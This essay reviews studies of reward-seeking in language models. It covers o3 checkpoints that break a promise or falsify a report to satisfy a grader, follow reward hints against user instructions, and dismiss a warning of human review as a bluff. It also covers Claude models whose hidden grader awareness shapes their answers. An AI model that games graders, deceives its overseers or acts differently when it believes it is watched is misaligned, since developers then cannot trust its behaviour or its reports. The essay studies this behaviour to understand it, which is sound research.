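The strongest result comes from a task in which the model had something to lose by following the grader. The model needed a particular editing tool to finish a programming job, but to get the necessary permissions, it had to promise its supervisor never to use that tool. It could therefore finish the job only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned from documents with these two preferences swapped. The team ran each copy about 300 times.

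| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. The belief that the grader wanted the job finished therefore barely changed its behaviour, whereas the belief that the grader wanted honesty had a large effect. The model became honest even though the documents about a grader who wanted honesty also described a leadership that wanted the task done. A second task, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar pattern.

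In a transcript the team selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that unit tests would decide its grade and that the tests would fail if it gave up. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. Both parties' wishes appear in its reasoning, so forgetfulness does not explain its choice.

The whole study covers only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The team also had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean that training on the documents had not worked. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways the team did not measure.

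### The same conflict in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried a simpler experiment, stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. The o3 checkpoints again tended to follow the grader's preference, but the late checkpoint did not do so more than the early one overall. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the gap in favour of the grader over the user was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one. When it appeared in the system's or the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other prompt-based tests also gave no consistent ranking of the two checkpoints.

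Small changes to the wording could reverse the result. For GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had received safety training, the two grader gaps were 19 and 40 points in one version of the test. Adding a line naming the task "subtle_bug" changed them to −9 and −5.

The team's explanation is that the later checkpoint reasons more about being tested, which makes its answers to a stated conflict unreliable. A few transcripts support this. In one, the model reasoned that the grader wanted double quotation marks, wondered whether the test was about loyalty to OpenAI's leadership, and then used single ones. The later checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its motive.

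These are good reasons to distrust the prompt version, but the team also distrusted it because it showed no increase in reward-seeking, which they expected to grow with training. They acknowledge that flat results would also be expected if reward-seeking had not grown. The evidence for growth therefore depends heavily on the document method.

### A hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which the user tells the model what number to produce, but a field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the instruction. Versions of o3 from later in its capabilities training followed the hint more often. The late version also followed it more often than the o3 that OpenAI released, across different wordings of the instruction.

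Over training, the model became more likely to follow hints when the field was labelled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow them when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". This suggests that the model understood the labels rather than acting on any conspicuous clue, since a model seeking reward would not try to increase a cost.

The researchers made the hint harder to read by writing it in Brainfuck, a deliberately obscure programming language. By the end of training, the model still decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. It also sometimes followed the hint after reading that doing so would be misaligned and that the researchers did not want it to, which is hard to explain as confusion about the instruction.

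Threats had a limited effect. The researchers told the model that a given percentage of answers would be checked against the user's instructions, and it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. Another version of the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions. In some of these cases, the model reasoned that the warning was a bluff because there would be too much text for anyone to read.

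The model reads the hint before doing anything, so the hint is a clue about the grader and not feedback on the model's work. A model can therefore pursue a described reward without ongoing feedback on its success. But one of the five inconsistent prompt-based tests by Højmark and colleagues was very similar, with a user asking for one kind of number and a stated grader rewarding the other. The increase in the toy environment may therefore not extend far beyond that environment's design.

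### What kind of motive this is

Researchers disagree about the motive behind this behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a classic reward-seeker as an agent that wants high reward in the current episode. A *schemer* is deceptively aligned, so it pleases the grader only to serve another goal. Schemers are more worrying because they might change their behaviour once graders no longer had power over them.

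In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that following the hint looked like the behavior of something close to a classic reward-seeker. The task is a kind of honesty test, and a model with long-term plans would have good reason to pass it, because taking the reward so openly would show developers that something was wrong and invite training to correct it.

One of the researchers replied that nobody could tell what the model's motive was. The model had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to think that open reward-seeking would count against it. It could also reasonably expect that cheating in a trivial game would not lead to expensive retraining. A model that had once worked out that pleasing graders served its long-term goal might keep pleasing them without thinking about the goal each time.

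The two also disagreed about the released o3, which followed the hint less. The commenter thought safety training had reduced the behaviour for mostly the right reasons. The researcher thought the model had partly learned to recognise alignment tests, and pointed out that the released o3 still reward hacks in ordinary use. The researcher was willing to bet that o3's lower rate of following the hint in the toy task depended on recognising the test, but had not run the experiment that would settle this.

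The researcher thought this model was unlikely to be pursuing a coherent long-term plan, because it was not capable enough. The disagreement is about what the evidence can establish. The reply is persuasive on that point, since the commenter's argument depends on the model believing that getting caught would have bad consequences for it. The grader gap does not show which of the two motives the model had either.

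### Signs of grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for *grader awareness*, a model's internal sense that something will grade its work, and reports the results in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions of the model that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor that read the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

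A model can expect to be graded without trying to earn a high grade, so grader awareness alone does not establish reward-seeking. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's view that Opus 4.8's improved ability to recognise tests did not affect its behaviour. That claim is about tests, so it does not establish how thoughts about grading affected the model during training.

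Anthropic tested for an effect directly in Claude Fable 5, according to system card passages that a commenter quotes in the discussion of the contrastive experiments. Using a tool that translates activations into ordinary language, Anthropic found grader awareness that the model did not mention in its reasoning. This awareness was more common in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. Most of the time the model seemed only to believe it would be graded, but in some cases it appeared to choose actions to satisfy the grader. Probes gave similar results, but another method of identifying concepts in the activations found nothing.

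Anthropic then steered the model's activations away from grader awareness. Three behaviours that Anthropic believed graders encouraged became less common, and the model's reward fell. This is causal evidence that the representations of grader awareness helped the model earn reward. However, the affected behaviours were mostly habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no striking increase in misaligned behaviour from the steering.

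The representations were also less active in ordinary use than in training. When Anthropic made training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the coding behaviours changed considerably, but grader awareness fell modestly at most. Something other than grader awareness must therefore have caused part of the change in behaviour.

Evidence that agents are interested in grading also comes from outside the laboratories' own tests. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that attacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

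### What visible feedback might add

The o3 and Claude results are evidence that a policy can pursue a reward it never observes. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour according to what it believed about a grader whose scores were not in its prompt. It got those beliefs from documents and did not need a test result to act on them.

None of these studies varied the visible feedback that a model received during training. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, and the reward hackers differ from their counterparts in whether they had Redwood's training. These comparisons therefore can't show how much, if at all, test results and error messages contributed to the increase in reward-seeking.

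Seeing test results could make an agent reason about a hidden grader either more or less. An agent that reads test results thousands of times has many chances to notice that something judges its work, and may start to think about the grader. But an agent with good tests also has less need to guess what the grader checks. If the public tests are identical to the private ones, a passing result already predicts the score, and reasoning about a hidden grader adds nothing. If the agent sees no results, guessing what the grader checks may be one of the few ways it can improve its score. Even a small advantage from guessing could matter over a long training run, as it does for an agent that learns to distinguish tasks that are graded differently.

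Experimenters could separate these effects by training three copies of one model on the same tasks with the same private grader. One copy would receive accurate test results, another would receive none, and the third would receive reports of similar length with no information about the score. The experimenters would then give each copy the opposing documents and compare the grader gaps. If accurate results increased reward-seeking, the first copy would have a larger gap than the other two. If test language alone were enough to increase it, the first and third copies would both have larger gaps than the second.

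The experimenters would also have to compare copies with similar success rates. An agent that can read its test results will solve more tasks and receive more reward, so a larger gap might otherwise reflect the amount of successful training and not the feedback. They could compare checkpoints with equal success rates, but those checkpoints might have had different amounts of training, so they should also compare the copies after equal numbers of updates.
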